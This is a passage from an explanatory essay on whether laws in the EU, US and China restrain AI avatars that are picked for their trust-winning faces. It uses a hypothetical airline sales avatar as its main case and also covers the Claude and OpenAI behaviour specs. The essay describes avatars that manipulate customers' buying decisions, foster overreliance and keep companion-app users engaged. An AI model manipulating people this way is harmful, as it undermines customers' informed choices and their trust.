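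Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio and video. Systems on the market before August had until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Customers can't see these marks, so the marks don't replace the notice or the label. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

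California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, wouldn't apply to the airline. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes chatbots used only for customer service, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). A companion app must give notice that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The operator must also tell any user it knows to be a minor that the chatbot is an AI, even if that is obvious. A legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), gives the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". The bill mainly requires disclosure, protocols for users who mention suicide, and extra protection for minors. A company could meet all three requirements and still tune a companion's face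 to keep adults talking.

The ticket-selling avatar passes these tests because it discloses that it is an AI. This disclosure may do little to reduce its appeal, since labeling a face as AI did not change trust on average in the experiment by Long's team.

### Not deceiving

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company says nothing false. Pictures can mislead as well as words. If the airline's avatar wore a pilot's uniform while vouching for an aircraft's safety, customers might reasonably conclude that a pilot had checked the aircraft.

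A smile is a much vaguer claim. At most it suggests goodwill, and no customer could point to a fact about the ticket that it misrepresented. Companies take a bigger risk when they tell people how to read an avatar. If a company says that nodding shows its agent has understood, and the agent nods just as often when it hasn't, a regulator has a specific claim to check.

The airline also doesn't tell customers that it chose the face because of its sales record. EU law on unfair commercial practices forbids misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. How the airline chose the face is probably not a characteristic of a flexible ticket, any more than the auditions for a television commercial would be.

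The AI Act separately bans some deceptive techniques, but the ban would not have helped Ana with her refund. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider a system that hallucinates misleading information prohibited if the provider has warned users that this can happen. Ana would have to rely on ordinary consumer or contract law, as the Air Canada customer relied on negligent misstatement.

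### Not exploiting weaknesses

The AI Act's strongest rule on persuasion is Article 5(1)(a), which bans certain manipulative AI. Article 5's prohibitions have been in place since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, added two paragraphs of new prohibitions, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

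To use Article 5(1)(a) against the airline, a regulator would have to show four things and a plausible causal link between them. The first is that somebody has put an AI system on the market or into use, which is clearly true here.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are mostly stimuli that people don't notice, such as images flashed briefly during a video, whereas customers can see the avatar's smile. But the Commission also describes influence as subliminal when the person remains unaware of its existence, workings or effects, and few customers would notice that a face had made them readier to buy. A regulator could argue this, but the same argument would apply to a great deal of ordinary advertising.

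The term "purposefully manipulative" fits better. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Commission uses it for techniques that exploit cognitive biases or other psychological vulnerabilities. The attractiveness halo is such a bias, and the airline picked its avatar by how well it changed what people bought. The ban can apply even if nobody intended harm, but not if the manipulation was incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. A vendor whose annotators preferred natural-looking clips, and who got extra smiles by accident, would therefore have a better defense than an airline that chose its avatar by sales. A swap test before launch could be part of that defense.

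The third requirement is that the technique materially distorts people's behavior. The 20,000 extra sales show that the avatar changed some decisions, which is more evidence than a regulator usually has about an advertisement. But the regulator must also show that the avatar appreciably impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision, and these customers knew the price and the terms. The Commission also distinguishes a substantial impact from a minor influence, and two extra buyers per hundred customers looks more like a minor influence.

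The case would most likely fail on the last requirement, significant harm. Financial loss counts, and the assessment considers its severity, scale and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case, and here no customer loses more than $40. The $800,000 total doesn't obviously make the harm significant, because it consists of small losses spread over many people, some of whom were happy with their ticket. If the same avatar persuaded retirees to put their savings into a risky investment, the case could easily meet this requirement.

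Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. If the airline's software learned which face sold the most tickets to customers over eighty and began showing it to them, that would come closer to a breach, though the regulator would still have to prove significant harm. Loneliness or grief alone does not place a customer in any of the listed groups, so her case would fall under the general ban instead.

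US law treats small losses differently. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The airline's $800,000 might therefore count, minus whatever the flexibility was worth to the buyers. The dispute would then be about whether customers could reasonably have avoided the loss. They could have said no, which probably makes the practice lawful. The FTC could argue that people can't guard against an influence they don't notice, but it would need better evidence than a two-point rise in sales.

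The EU's unfair commercial practices law has a lower threshold than the AI Act. A regulator must show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision to buy, but does not have to prove significant harm. The practice must also be misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional standards, and using a pleasant presenter is not in itself any of these.

Personalizing the avatar would also bring in the EU's data protection law. If the airline used records of Ana's earlier calls to choose the face she trusts most, it would be processing her personal data, which the law requires it to do fairly. Fairness rules out processing that is unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. Ana might well expect the airline to remember her seat preference, but not to work out which facial features reassure her. If the avatar also used her camera to read her emotions and time its smiles,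 Article 50 of the AI Act would require the airline to tell her.

Five Chinese agencies issued rules specifically for humanlike AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, on April 10, 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The measures took effect on July 15. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, identifies their central concern as "anthropomorphic inducement", the use of humanlike qualities to lead people on, which seems very close to the worry about trusted faces. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026). They would cover a companion avatar tuned to keep people talking, but probably not an avatar that sells a ticket in two minutes.

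The Cyberspace Administration has sought comments on separate draft rules for "digital virtual humans", which Han Kun described in April as filling a gap between chatbots and physical robots. Those rules could matter more to the airline because they cover how a virtual figure looks and the personality it presents.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced by the consumer group BEUC with a legal clinic at Sciences Po, tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concluded that the EU's AI, data protection and consumer laws are promising but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency and overreliance.

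### Not inviting more trust than is warranted

The winning avatar raised sales without improving the ticket, so the trust it gained was not based on the product's quality. Of the laws discussed here, Article 50 comes closest to addressing this. Its notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and, in the Commission's words, "calibrate their trust in the content". But a notice that an agent is an AI has the same wording whether the agent is right 95% of the time or 60%, so it can change how cautious people are in general but can't help them tell a reliable system from an unreliable one.

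Some developers have set their own standards for how their models treat people. In *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. They accept reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection", which is a useful test for the airline's avatar. A customer might endorse buying the ticket because her plans could change, but she is unlikely to endorse buying it because of the presenter's face.

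The constitution also says that people's trust in an AI should depend on how reliable it is, which is almost exactly the fourth duty. But it is about Claude's conduct. In a relay, Claude could write every sentence honestly while the airline chose the face and a separate system added the smile. Anthropic could fully meet its own standard while the customer still saw an avatar chosen to increase sales.

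OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also tells models not to flatter users. The word "scaled" could be important because a push that barely affects each customer can have a large total effect across a million of them. But OpenAI describes its default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and in Ibrahim's experiments, training a model to be warmer made it less accurate. That is a reason to test whether OpenAI's default style has the same effect.

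The early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a heading requiring models to always use the preset voice, as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Such a rule stops a model from changing its voice mid-conversation, perhaps to imitate somebody. It doesn't govern how OpenAI picks the preset voices, which is when selection for trust would happen. OpenAI could extend its rule against manipulation to that choice, for example by refusing to pick voices according to how long they keep people talking.

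Avatar makers are better placed than model developers to set rules about faces. HeyGen and Synthesia, another video avatar company, require a real person's consent before a customer can copy their likeness. This protects the person being copied, but not the people who will later trust that face. It matters least for invented faces, because there is nobody to ask for consent.

### The comparison with advertising

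The obvious defense of these avatars is that companies have always used appearance and manner to win trust. Advertisers hire attractive actors, shops prefer friendly staff, and airlines trained flight attendants to smile long before AI could generate faces. Nobody expects a salesman to warn customers that his kind face may influence them. If the law allows all this, it seems odd to object to an avatar that openly says it is an AI.

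The law largely allows appealing avatars. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many persuasive techniques common in advertising are legitimate because they are transparent and respect people's autonomy. It adds that, under the Commission's approach, an AI system that appeals to emotions falls outside the ban on manipulation if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. The ticket-selling avatar fits this description fairly well, though it may not be open about how the airline chose its face. A ban on appealing avatars would also be hard to write, since every avatar has some face, and human competitors could still use smiles to win trust.

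Avatars allow much stronger selection for appeal than hiring does. If appeal follows a bell curve, an airline that hires the most appealing of five applicants can expect someone about 1.16 standard deviations above average. If it picks the most appealing of 1,000 generated faces, it can expect one about 3.24 above. The airline can also show that face to every customer at once, or give different customers different faces, and keep adjusting them as sales come in. A human agent may decide not to push a ticket on a customer who seems confused, but an avatar's face will stay just as encouraging.

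But these are differences of degree, and they are smaller for advertising than for service work. Advertisers already choose actors from many candidates and test commercials on audiences before broadcasting them. If selecting for appeal were wrong in itself, much of television would be wrong too.

What people expect from the presenter matters more. Someone watching a commercial knows the actor is there to sell and can discount the charm, but a customer asking a support agent how long she has to claim a refund has less reason to be on guard. The law often treats human sellers and advisers differently for similar reasons. A financial adviser can owe clients a duty to act in their best interest, while a car salesperson generally does not.

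The comparison with advertising is therefore a good defense of an avatar that only sells, but a much weaker defense of one that people consult. The airline's avatar does both. It can answer Ana's question about her refund and offer her a flexible ticket in the next sentence, with the same face and voice. Anyone writing a rule that holds advisers to a higher standard would have to decide which part of that conversation it covers.
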